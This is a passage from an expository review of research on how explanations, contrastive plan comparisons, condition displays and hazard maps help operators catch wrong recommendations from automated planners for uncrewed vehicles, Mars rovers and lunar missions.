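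The most encouraging result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Its participants also directed uncrewed vehicles and chose between two plans from an automated agent. They used each of three displays for eight missions, and the agent's first choice was wrong on three of the eight. The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for considerations such as speed and coverage. The third also showed specific uncertainties, for instance that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way.

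*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports the acceptance and rejection rates. With three of every eight recommendations wrong, these rates correspond to the following errors per 100 missions.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Right plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 15.0 | 16.9 |
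| Reasoning added | 87% | 67% | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| Uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Here the fullest display prevented almost ten acceptances of wrong plans per 100 missions, compared with 0.25 in the Western Australia experiment. The hit rate did not fall, so the uncertainty notes did not make people suspicious of everything. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no heavier workload. The main weakness is that each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so one lucky or careless decision could change that person's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

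*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared three levels of transparency in a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues count it among the experiments that found more accurate use of advice with no increase in time or workload. An earlier report from Stowers's group, covered in Bhaskara's review, compared a display that showed the reasoning with one that added projected outcomes and another that also added uncertainty. Hits were highest with all of this information, but participants rated that version the least usable. The earlier report did not include the statistics needed to judge either difference, so it adds little evidence that uncertainty notes help people reject bad plans.

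*Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency led participants to agree more often and reject fewer wrong recommendations. It also reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. This is worse than the Western Australia result, where participants became more inclined to agree but still discriminated better overall.

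One likely reason for the disagreement is that the faults were in different places. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's supporting information was always accurate. When its recommendations were wrong, it had left out other information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, that participants received in separate messages. A clear account of the agent's reasoning could help them notice the omission. In the Western Australia task, the explanation itself contained the faults, so participants had to check its details before relying on it.

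The comparison displays also differed. Participants who saw only a plan caught 55 percent of the wrong recommendations, which left plenty of room for improvement. The basic display in Western Australia included a map and a list of alerts, and participants who used it caught 72 percent. Frequent mistakes may also have kept people alert, since the agent in the American experiment was wrong 37.5 percent of the time and the Recommender 25 percent. Gegoff and colleagues found that fuller reasoning helped participants correctly reject recommendations when they knew that the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable.

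An explanation may also sometimes replace the check it was meant to support. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify an aid's advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. They used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice when more money was at stake. With a more transparent display, they used it less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues regard the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. The time saved is harder to justify for a rover drive that nobody can stop from Earth, because the operator may be skipping the only check that does not depend on the system's own explanation.

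The amount and kind of detail matter too. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied people guiding a convoy while an automated agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. According to Bhaskara's review, the second group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than either of the others. Adding the report's age removed most of the benefit, apparently because the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour earlier might or might not have cleared.

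This is a warning for anyone who puts dates beside the inputs to a rover route. Planners need to know that an image is old, but a date alone leaves them to work out whether its age matters. A better label would say what could have changed since the image was taken, such as "taken before the last drive; does not show the new wheel tracks". Wright and colleagues did not test whether that wording would restore the benefit.

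## Answering why this plan and not another

The displays in those experiments showed the reasoning behind a plan. An operator who expected a different plan often has a narrower question, such as why the route passes east of a crater when the western side looks shorter. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing the recommended plan with an alternative the operator names.

Naming the alternative matters because the same question can have different meanings. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks and not other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, "Why does the rover turn here?" could mean "Why not go straight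 on?" or "Why not turn sooner?", and the answers may have little in common.

### Making the software plan the alternative

According to Krarup and colleagues, Fox, Long and Magazzeni had already singled out the "why" question in 2017 as an important one for explainable AI. Krarup's group built a working procedure for answering it:

1. The user chooses a question about the plan, such as why a robot does not unload a particular pallet.
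2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the robot must unload that pallet.
3. The same planning program solves the problem again with the constraint added.
4. The screen shows the old and new plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that the program has added, removed or moved.

The user can then accept either plan or add another constraint to the new one. The user doesn't need a complete alternative plan in mind to begin, because the program fills in everything the question leaves open.

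The procedure changes only the problem given to the planning program, so in principle it works with any program that reads the same standard planning language. But users can only make requests in terms the program can represent. A rover driver could ask for a route that avoids a certain waypoint, but not one that avoids soft sand if the program has no way to represent sand.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) lists other difficulties. The software may misread the question and explain the wrong thing. The new plan may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the question, and in a large plan those differences could hide the important one. Users would then need a summary of the main differences.

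### An invented example with two routes

A comparison of plans is easier to check if it shows what makes their scores differ. In an invented example, a system recommends Route B, which is 150 metres long, and the operator asks why it did not choose Route A, which is only 120. The system scores each route with a penalty of one point per metre, plus 1,000 points multiplied by the chance of getting stuck.

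| | Route A | Route B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 120 | 150 | A is cheaper by 30 |
| Chance of getting stuck | 8% | 1% | |
| Expected cost of getting stuck | 80 | 10 | B is cheaper by 70 |
| **Total** | **200** | **160** | **B is cheaper by 40** |

Route B wins because its lower risk outweighs the extra distance. To find the risk p at which Route A would cost the same, set the totals equal:

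$$120 + 1000p = 160, \quad \text{so } p = 0.04$$

B is therefore the better plan unless A's risk is below 4 percent. The operator only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that number, not whether 8 percent is exactly right. A driver who thinks the risk is between 6 and 10 percent can accept B, while one who thinks it is nearer 2 percent has a specific reason to object.

This is a simple case of a counterfactual explanation, which shows how an input would have to change for the output to change. *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration* (Luebbers, Chang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such explanations would be particularly informative when a rover can no longer follow its planned route.

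The 4 percent threshold holds only if the other numbers are right. B is the better route only if A's risk exceeds B's by more than three percentage points. If the true risks were 5 and 3 percent, A would cost 170 and B 180, so A would be the better route even though its risk is above the threshold. An interface could guard against this by giving a threshold for each input. For the result to change, B's risk would have to rise from 1 to 5 percent, or the penalty for getting stuck would have to fall from 1,000 units to about 430.

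Instruments can measure the other inputs but not the penalty. The penalty sets how much risk to accept in exchange for less driving, so the operator has to judge whether it matches what the team wants.

The operator also needs to know which alternatives are worth asking about. In a replay of one of Perseverance's AI-planned drives, black lines show other paths the rover evaluated, as Kuthunur describes in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. These lines are a good starting point, but on their own they don't show how close each path came to being chosen.

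### What people asked, and what they thought of the answers

To find out what people want to know about a plan, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90 percent of all 168 fitted one of the contrastive forms the software could handle.

| Question | Number asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan at all? | 75 |
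| Why this action and not that one? | 35 |
| Why at this time, or in this order? | 24 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Only one question in ten was about a missing action. The plans may have had few obvious gaps, but the result also fits what is known about omission errors, which is that people question what they can see. If operators do the same, a tool that explains only when asked will do little to expose a missing keep-out zone.

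The study covered settings where people know the planning problem well. Krarup and colleagues contrast it with a study of people assessing an AI player of the video game StarCraft, in which more than 70 percent of the questions began with "what". Its researchers thought players were trying to uncover hidden information about the game. A rover driver may also need to ask "what" questions first. At Perseverance's sand corridor, "What images did you use?" would have been more useful than "Why not go further left?"

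Replanning also has to be fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues tested replanning speed with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems, some of which involved scheduling a space station crew. On every problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the time needed to find a first plan. But for 86 questions, the program found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems.

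Thirty of those 86 failures came from the 120 questions about why an action was in the plan at all, the type people had asked most often. To answer, the program has to find a plan without the action. If it finds none, the action may be essential, or the program may have run out of time. An interface should show which is the case, because proof that no plan works without the action is a much stronger reason to accept the plan than a failure to find an alternative in three minutes.

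Sometimes the constraint led to a better plan. On one hard problem about moving crates, the original plan took 256 units of time, and adding one of the random constraints produced a plan that took 85 fewer. The program had not found the better plan because it could not search every possibility. A contrastive question can most clearly catch a bad recommendation when the operator suggests an alternative that turns out to be better by the system's own measure.

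The second user study tested the display with twenty volunteers, who used the software to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plans, but only half saw the coloured differences and highlighted costs. That half asked more questions on average (5.1 against 3.7) and spent about three minutes longer with the system. Their median satisfaction was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others.

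The difference was statistically significant, although the analysis seems to have treated each questionnaire answer as independent when every person gave several. The more serious limit is that the study measured satisfaction, and the warehouse plan was already the best possible one, so participants had no bad recommendation to catch. Both groups also received contrastive explanations, so the study did not compare them with any other kind.

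Some participants also wanted more than a comparison. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another asked for the logic behind each choice. Two coloured timetables show what changed and how much it cost, but the user still has to work out why. A breakdown like the one for Routes A and B would provide part of that argument.

Similar tools are appearing for other remote vehicles. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes one that helps operators specify a mission, explains the resulting plan and lets them explore alternatives. The help with specification could be especially valuable because it comes before planning, when a missing goal can still be added. The tool is still in development, and the paper illustrates it with an example walkthrough.

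### How Crosscheck explains a missing activity

Perseverance's planners have a tool called Crosscheck for answering one contrastive question, why an activity is not in the schedule. Their scheduling program, Copilot, places the activities the team has requested one at a time, starting with the highest priority, and never moves an activity after placing it. If a later activity no longer fits, Copilot leaves it out, and Crosscheck looks for the reason.

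*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* describes how Crosscheck explains why an activity was left out of the plan. Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in scheduling at which the activity would no longer have fit. To find it, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only some of the higher-priority ones, halving the range of possible points each time.

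Suppose that eight activities have priority over a one-hour observation with the rover's arm, and the observation fails to fit. In this invented case, the search might run as follows:

- With only the first four activities, the observation fits, so the trouble starts later.
- With the first six, it fails.
- With the first five, it fits, so the trouble starts with the sixth activity, which is a drive.

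That took three runs. With 64 higher-priority activities, it would take about six.

The shortcut assumes that once the observation has failed to fit, adding more activities will not make it fit again. This is usually reasonable, because lower-priority activities cannot move the ones already in place and mostly use up time and energy. An exception is an activity that provides something the observation needs, such as stowing the drill. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

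Shared heating could be another exception. The rover has to warm its arm before using it, and two arm activities close together can share the heating. The observation might therefore lack energy in a trial with four activities, fit when a fifth has already warmed the arm, and fail again when a seventh drains the battery. After the failure at four, the search would not consider later activities, so it would direct the planner away from the seventh, which caused the failure in the full schedule.

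After finding the step, Crosscheck works out which constraints clash. For each one, it calculates the times when the activity could run. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a set with no shared period long enough for the activity. For the arm observation, the permitted times might be:

| Constraint | Permitted times |
|---|---|
| Hours the scientists allow | 10:00–13:00 |
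| After the drive has finished | 12:30–17:00 |
| Arm not in use by another activity | 10:00–14:00 and 15:00–17:00 |

Each constraint alone leaves room for an hour's work, as do the first and third together and the second and third together. But the first and second together leave only the half hour from 12:30 to 13:00, so they are the smallest set that explains the failure. The planner could extend the allowed hours to 13:30 or arrange for the drive to finish by 12:00, but changing the arm's other work would not help.

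Crosscheck identifies the constraints that would have to change, and the planner decides which of them can be changed. In one example from the paper, an activity clashes with a radio session. The science planners could hardly change the rule about what may run during the session, but they could widen the range of hours allowed for the activity. In 2020, explicit suggestions for how to change a constraint were still future work.

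Energy shortages are harder to explain because they build up over many activities. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, largest user first. In the paper's sample list, heating for the wheels and the arm uses more than 90 percent of the energy, which a planner looking only at the science activities might not guess. But the 2020 version also listed activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused a later shortage.

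JPL tested Crosscheck with its intended users, the science planners, in weekly sessions before Perseverance landed. The planners' feedback was positive, and in most cases they could see what to change just from the short notes attached to a failed activity. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. The paper gives no success rates or times, so it is unclear how much faster or more accurate Crosscheck made the planners.

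Those sessions also would not show whether planners catch a bad schedule. When an activity is left out, planners know something is wrong and need help fixing it, but when the scheduler puts an activity at an unsuitable time, they first have to notice. The paper says that users can usually infer the missing constraint by inspecting such a schedule, but that assumes they have already spotted the mistake.

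### Predicting and reconstructing the onboard planner's choices

Since October 2023, a version of the same scheduler has also run on the rover. Before then, people on Earth fixed the start times and allowed generous margins. Activities on Curiosity had taken 28 percent less time than predicted on average, and much of the time saved was wasted. Now the team sends the rover a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and other constraints. The onboard planner chooses when each activity starts, when the rover sleeps and when it warms its equipment.

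The rover's onboard planner reschedules when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes at an unexpected time, and at regular intervals. According to Chien's 2026 talk *Trusted AI on Mars*, it revises the schedule 16 times a day on average, and by December 2025 it had handled more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols. People still choose the activities. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) says that the team will not tell the rover to drive and then find out the next day that it drilled instead.

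The new planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), and Chien and colleagues say that idle time has fallen significantly. Some of the gain comes from optional activities, which run only if the rover has resources to spare. In an earlier talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) reported an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities.

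The drawback is that the team can no longer read the day's events from the plan it sent. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools that help. Copilot uses the same underlying algorithms as the onboard planner, so it can draw up a likely schedule, and Crosscheck explains any failures while there is still time to fix them. SSim, a simulator built from parts of the flight software, then runs through the day and reschedules as the rover would.

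The team first considered simulating many possible outcomes, much as Castano and colleagues did with 10,000 scenarios for their imaginary Neptune mission. The team settled on simulating the most likely outcome and reacting to real problems. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because limits on timing, heating and parallel work leave the rover few ways to spend its day. It might not be enough for a mission with fewer such limits.

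Afterwards, the rover sends back a record of what it ran and what it expected to do next. One tool displays how the schedule changed during the day. Another, AutoRML, copies the original plan and updates its times from the rover's latest data, so that the team can see what happened in a familiar format. The team also uses that copy to start the next simulation.

Reconstruction shows what the planner did, but operators may still find its choices odd. An experienced operator might expect the rover to wait for a warmer hour, when it would need less heating. The onboard planner usually starts an activity as soon as it can instead of searching for the best schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, their activities will start at the earliest permitted time, even when that wastes energy.

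A good contrastive explanation would reflect how the planner made its choice. If an operator asks why the rover took a picture at 10:00 and not at noon, the true answer may be that 10:00 was the earliest time allowed. A table comparing energy use at the two times would then misrepresent the choice, because the planner may never have compared them. The table could still be useful as advice, since it might show that a later window would save energy next time.

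### Sound reasoning from wrong inputs

A correct account of the planner's logic does not reveal a wrong input, as the sand corridor and Perseverance's power predictions both show. In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues reported that the mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them. The ground model was conservative, so it sometimes predicted too little energy for an activity that the rover could complete.

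Crosscheck would then correctly report that the activity did not fit for lack of energy. A planner who accepted that answer might cut the activity or spend time rearranging the schedule around a shortage that did not exist. The team worked around this by marking such activities as optional, which kept them out of the ground calculation. Hazelrig and colleagues note that the optional activities often ran even when the ground model would have ruled them out.

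Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. To work within the limits of the rover's hardware and existing software, engineers built workarounds into how the onboard planner handles heating. These reduced the safety margins, sometimes below zero. Users could not see the workarounds, so the rover occasionally seemed not to "obey the laws of physics". An operator could follow every step of the planner's reasoning and still not know that a margin on the screen was smaller than it looked.

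The simulator cannot fully protect against this either, because it also relies on predicted battery charge and temperatures. Operators would need to see those predictions beside the rover's latest measurements.

The same problem could make the comparison between Routes A and B wrong. Suppose Route B crosses sand that does not show up in orbital images, so the true chance of getting stuck there is 10 percent, not 1. Route B's cost would be 250, making the operator's Route A, at 200, the better choice. The table would still add up, and an operator using the 4 percent threshold would check the ground along Route A, when the sand is on Route B. Asking about a third route would not help, because the system would evaluate it from the same images.

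## Showing areas of risk and the conditions behind them

Explaining a system's reasoning is different from showing the operator the situation it assessed. A note can explain that the planner excluded the northern slope as too steep, but a map of the slopes lets the operator judge any route, including ones the planner never evaluated. An operator who can see the ground may also notice sand that was missing from the system's data, which no explanation of the system's reasoning would reveal.

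Bad weather, uncertainty about the vehicle's position or a small margin before some limit can each make a plan unsafe, as can terrain. Showing these conditions lets operators form their own judgement, provided that the data are independent of the planner's.

### Approving or aborting a landing on Mars

Researchers at Georgia Tech ran a series of online experiments on the effect of showing the situation. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" proposed a descent path and recommended for or against flying it. The researchers fixed its answers in advance so that every participant faced the same errors.

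Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, describe the full task:

1. The participant looks at three screens of conditions, which show the positions of navigation satellites, the weather (including dust storms) and the angle at which the probe will enter the atmosphere.
2. The participant judges whether the conditions are safe enough for a landing, then sees the AI's answer to the same question.
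3. Six charts describe the proposed path. They cover speed at each altitude, heating rate, total heat, acceleration, position and confidence in the landing. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous ranges.
4. The participant decides whether to land, sees the AI's recommendation and then makes a final decision.

Participants in the comparison group skipped the conditions and started with the charts, but they also saw the shading. The experiments therefore tested what the conditions add to a display that already marks danger, not whether the shading itself helps.

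Ninety people took part in each of two phases. In the first, the AI was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people who had seen the conditions gave answers that matched it 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 percent for people who had not. Once people saw the recommendation, agreement rose to about 90 percent in every group. When a system makes no mistakes, deferring to it works as well as understanding the situation.

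In the second phase, the AI was right about only 60 percent of the landings. It failed in certain weather, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Here the conditions made a significant difference to how often people sided with the AI when it was wrong (p = 0.0006). Their agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40 percent, a notable drop, though they still accepted many bad landings. In the Western Australia experiment with uncrewed vehicles, a much fuller account of the system's reasoning had barely changed how often people accepted wrong plans.

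The task made the AI's errors easier to catch than they might be in a real mission, though. Srivastava and colleagues designed the errors so that novices could detect them. The AI's judgement of the conditions was also always correct, even in the phase where its recommendations were often wrong. Participants who saw the conditions therefore received a reliable second opinion as well as more information. A real system that misjudged a dust storm when planning a landing might well show the same mistake on the conditions screen.

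### Conditions compared with a one-sentence explanation

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare showing people the conditions with showing them an explanation of the AI's recommendation. The 180 participants were in four groups. One group had only the charts, and the other three also saw the conditions, the explanation, or both. The AI was again right 60 percent of the time.

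The explanation was a single sentence naming two or three charts. One example was that the heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, the sentence named charts that contradicted it or were ambiguous. Participants could see that those charts did not support the recommendation, which made this explanation unusually easy to check.

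Final decisions were right about 70 percent of the time in the group with no aid and about 80 percent in each of the other three. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 60 percent of the time. The improvement over no aid was statistically significant for all three aids, but the differences between the aids were not. Seeing both the conditions and the explanation brought no clear gain over seeing only one of them.

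The groups did differ in how much the AI influenced them, which Srivastava and Feigh measured as the share of decisions that people changed to match its recommendation. This share was slightly higher for people who saw only the explanation than for people who saw the conditions, with or without the explanation. Srivastava and Feigh take this as a sign that explanations encourage reliance on the AI, while conditions support people's own judgement.

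The timing of the two aids could also explain the extra sway. Participants saw the conditions before their first decision and the explanation after it, so the explanation could improve results only by changing people's minds. Even a perfect explanation would therefore produce some extra sway. Being swayed is also harmful only when the AI is wrong, and the overall sway figure includes cases where the AI was right.

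The statistics for sway are also weaker than they look. The paper reports a p value below 0.0001, but the test result printed beside it (F = 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p value of about 0.02. The difference still passes the usual threshold, but by a much smaller margin.

Another apparent weakness matters less than one might expect. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often their final decisions agreed with the AI's (p = 0.11). The researchers treat 60 percent as the ideal, since the AI was right that often. But a person who agreed with a random 60 percent of the recommendations would match that ideal and be right only 52 percent of the time:

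$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Total agreement can also stay the same while decisions improve. Suppose an aid raises the hit rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations by 15. If 60 of every 100 recommendations are right, people would accept six more right ones and six fewer wrong ones. Agreement would not change, but accuracy would rise by 12 points. The accuracy figures and the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations are therefore more informative than total agreement.

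A more serious problem is that the researchers recruited new people for only two of the four groups. For the other two, which had no aid or saw only the conditions, they reused results from their earlier experiments. Any difference between the earlier and later recruits could have affected the comparison. The 2024 paper also does not independently confirm the benefit of showing conditions, because it counts some of the same people again.

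The participants were recruited online and needed no relevant experience. They watched training videos and had to get five of six practice landings right before they could continue. Each then judged only ten landings, without learning whether the decisions were correct. A flight controller would know far more about entry and descent but would face errors that nobody had designed to be noticeable.

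It is also unclear whether people should have to rate each chart. Some participants had to mark all six as good, bad or maybe, while others only looked at them. The paper's table shows that rating had a significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.0137), but the text beneath it says that only the aids had a significant effect. The test statistic in the table matches its p value, so the text is more likely to be wrong. In the earlier experiment, people who rated the charts did somewhat better with the unreliable AI, but the difference was not significant.

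Rating the charts also accounted for most of the extra time people spent. The amount of extra time is unclear because the paper reports an average of roughly three seconds for the group with no aid, which is hard to believe for a task with six charts and two decisions. Participants with any of the aids reported more mental demand than those without, but only slightly more frustration.

Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that people who saw the conditions were better at pinpointing when the AI failed. They list no measure in which participants named those circumstances, so this is an inference from participants' decisions. The study's design made the result likely, because the AI failed in certain weather and only the groups that saw the conditions could see the weather. More surprisingly, these groups' final decisions were no more accurate than those of people who read one sentence.

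The experiments support showing mission operators the conditions that are known to cause the system to make errors. The experiments are less helpful when nobody knows what those conditions are, and adding more screens in the hope of including the right one would take up the operators' time. The exact form of the screens may matter less. According to Srivastava and Feigh, another experiment in the series found similar performance and trust whether it presented the conditions more or less abstractly.

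### Colouring a map by the cost of the route

An operator who sees slope, distance and sunlight on separate displays has to combine them. A map can instead merge them into one colour that shows the cost of travelling from each place. This extends the earlier cost comparison between two routes to every point on the map. Cummings, Marquez and Roy tested such a map at MIT, as described in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*.

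Thirty-four volunteers, mostly graduate students, planned walking routes on the Moon with a program called PATH. They drew a route around obstacles and through an area of interest, and the program calculated its cost. They could then adjust the route to lower the cost, with a penalty for taking more than four minutes. Each participant used one of three maps. One had ordinary contour lines, another used colours to show the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from each place, and the third combined the two.

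All the participants worked with four definitions of cost: distance, walking time (which depends on distance and slope), the energy an astronaut would use, and an "exploration" cost. The exploration cost multiplied the energy by a score for the sun's position, because poor contrast makes it hard to navigate on the Moon.

In two further trials, the researchers warned participants that PATH's costs were now inaccurate and showed them examples of the errors. The table shows how much more participants' routes cost, on average, than the cheapest possible route.

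| What the route had to minimise | With accurate costs | With inaccurate costs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3% | Not tested |
| Walking time | 26% | 22% |
| Exploration cost | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The type of map made no significant difference overall. Participants said afterwards that they had generally started with the shortest route whichever map they had, so the colours gave them little useful information.

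The poor results for walking time surprised the researchers, who had expected the more complicated costs to cause more trouble. They suspect that walking time reacted too strongly to small changes. In one example, a small adjustment to a route changed its walking time by 26 percent, while a larger adjustment to the same route changed a more complicated cost by only 2.6 percent. People watching the cost graph saw large jumps with every attempt and struggled to tell when they had found a good route.

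Cummings and colleagues found that the colours seemed to help in one case, when PATH's walking times were inaccurate. People with coloured maps then produced better routes than they had with accurate times, while people with only contour lines did not improve significantly. But everyone had already solved the same problem once, before the researchers rotated the map to disguise the repetition, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The colours did not help in this way with the exploration cost.

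Adjusting a route sometimes made it worse. With inaccurate walking times, six of the 34 participants submitted a route with a higher cost than their first attempt, by 17 percent on average. With an inaccurate exploration cost, 12 did so, but their routes were only 3 percent worse. When the costs were accurate, this happened with 2 percent of routes. An operator who changes a sound recommendation because of inaccurate cost figures could also make it worse.

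The experiment shows that merging several kinds of risk into one colour may not help people choose a better route. Several participants with colour maps also said they relied more on the plain elevation profile once they knew the costs were unreliable, which is a reason to keep the underlying measurements easy to access. Participants did not have to accept or reject recommendations, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about catching bad ones.

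### NEREUS and alternative routes for moonwalks

*NEREUS* (Wu, Hwang and Bietz) applies similar ideas to flight controllers who have to reroute astronauts during a moonwalk. When a new hazard is discovered, the prototype offers the shortest route, the safest route and one that balances the two. The controller can choose one or draw another for the software to assess.

The proposed software would first search for routes many times, applying a different penalty for risky ground each time. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that astronauts on each route would get back to base, using factors such as the energy and oxygen they would need. To pick the balanced route, the software would combine the estimated travel time T with a risk score R:

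$$C = \alpha T + (1 - \alpha)R$$

The weight α runs from 0, where only risk counts, to 1, where only time counts. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, a fast route scores 0.2 for time and 0.7 for risk, while a slow route scores 0.6 and 0.1. The route with the lower combined score wins. If α is 0.5, that is the slow route, with 0.35 against 0.45. If α is 0.7, it is the fast route, with 0.35 against 0.45. The controller needs to see the weight, because the label "balanced" could describe either setting.

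The probability of return also needs careful labelling. All twelve Apollo moonwalkers came home, so a model has no failed returns from real moonwalks to learn from. Its estimates would have to be based on simulations or expert judgement, and a precise percentage could make them seem more reliable than they are.

The prototype uses crosshatching to mark terrain where the data are incomplete and dashed lines to mark the affected parts of a route. Trend lines show how the risk changes along the route, and a short text describes specific hazards. At Perseverance's sand corridor, crosshatching might have prompted a driver to look at the ground-level images, if the software could detect that the orbital images were not clear enough.

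Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether any of this helps controllers choose better routes. They set out to study the speed and accuracy of decisions but report only ratings and comments from four 45-minute Zoom sessions. Participants rated their trust in the system at 6 out of 7 on average. That average may come from fewer than four people, because most of the reported spreads are exactly what two people's answers would produce, such as 3 and 6 for mental demand.

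The participants' comments are more useful than their ratings. Participants relied most on the bars showing the risk of each route. They disagreed about what "time margin" meant and had trouble telling the coloured routes apart. They also overlooked the oxygen and battery indicators, which were beneath other panels, so they could trust the display highly and still miss the information that might matter most in an emergency. Wu and colleagues plan to keep those indicators always visible and to run simulations with expert operators.

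### Hazard maps for the VIPER rover

VIPER is a NASA rover that will search for water ice near the Moon's south pole. Its tools are much closer to operational use than NEREUS, but they have yet to guide a rover on the Moon. NASA cancelled the original mission in July 2024, but *Rover Design and Mission Operations* (Fong, 2025) reports that the rover, its software and its operating procedures were complete and ready for flight by April 2025. NASA has since reinstated the mission. The rover is now in final testing, according to NASA, and a Blue Moon Mark 1 lander is due to carry it to the Moon in 2027.

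Drivers on Earth will see the result of a command within six to ten seconds, according to NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations*. They can therefore choose one short stretch at a time and look again before the next. *VERVE* (Wheeler, Allan and Gyorfi, 2025) describes an interface in which the driver takes a pair of pictures, checks the ground ahead and places a waypoint up to eight metres away. Each cycle takes about five minutes.

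Software on Earth turns each pair of pictures into a hazard map. It reconstructs the terrain, estimates the slopes and the height of obstacles such as rocks, and compares them with the rover's limits. It then gives every visible 10-centimetre square a hazard score. The map usually covers a wedge of ground from about one to fifteen metres in front of the camera.

Drivers normally look at the combined score to see quickly where the rover can go. For a risky stretch or a drilling site, they can open separate layers for slope, contours and obstacle height. This avoids one weakness of the cost map in the MIT experiment, because a driver who doubts the score can see what went into it.

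The scores still depend on the shape of the ground, so a patch of loose soil with a harmless shape could look safe, as with Perseverance's AutoNav. According to NASA's description of the mission, the drivers make this judgement, and they also consider how well the rover is likely to move over the terrain. NASA's *Part 2*, a 2023 article on the mission's use of AI, similarly says that the drivers weigh the hazard software's conclusions against many other sources.

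The interface also shows uncertainty about the rover's position by drawing an ellipse around the rover's model on the map. If a rock lies two metres from the planned path, an ellipse extending half a metre from the rover means the path is probably clear, while one extending three metres means the rover may already be on course to hit the rock. A single dot would look the same in both cases. Drivers can also compare landmarks in recent images with the orbital map, since a mismatch suggests that the estimated position is wrong.

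Similarly, an orange border marks older pictures, and other markers show whether the rover or its main camera has moved since the latest picture. A date alone would not show this movement, which could make the picture misleading.

Wheeler and colleagues describe these features but do not test their effect on drivers' errors. NASA planned more than a year of training for its ten drivers, mostly in detailed simulations. Those simulations would be a good place to remove a rock from a hazard map and see how many drivers noticed the rock in the pictures.

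### SHERPA's plans and the margins within them

A separate system, SHERPA (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025), recommends where VIPER should go over the whole mission. It builds a plan from segments, each covering a journey to a site and the work there. It simulates many sequences of segments with random variation and looks for the one that scores best. It then finds the points where the plan is most likely to fail and adds alternative branches for them.

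Human planners can change the route, the work sites or the conditions for switching to another branch. SHERPA can then test the revised plan in simulations that vary the rover's speed, power use and activity lengths, and that include problems such as lost communications. It reports measures of how robust the plan is and how much science it would deliver.

Those measures matter because a plan can obey every rule and still have little margin for error. When Earth drops below the horizon for about two weeks each month, the rover must park where it will never be in shadow for more than 50 hours at a stretch. Suppose the longest shadows at two parking places last 35 and 49 hours. If a display marked both as "safe", a planner could not see that the first has 15 hours of margin and the second has only one. The shadow maps typically advance in two-hour steps, so even a small error could put the second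 place over the limit.

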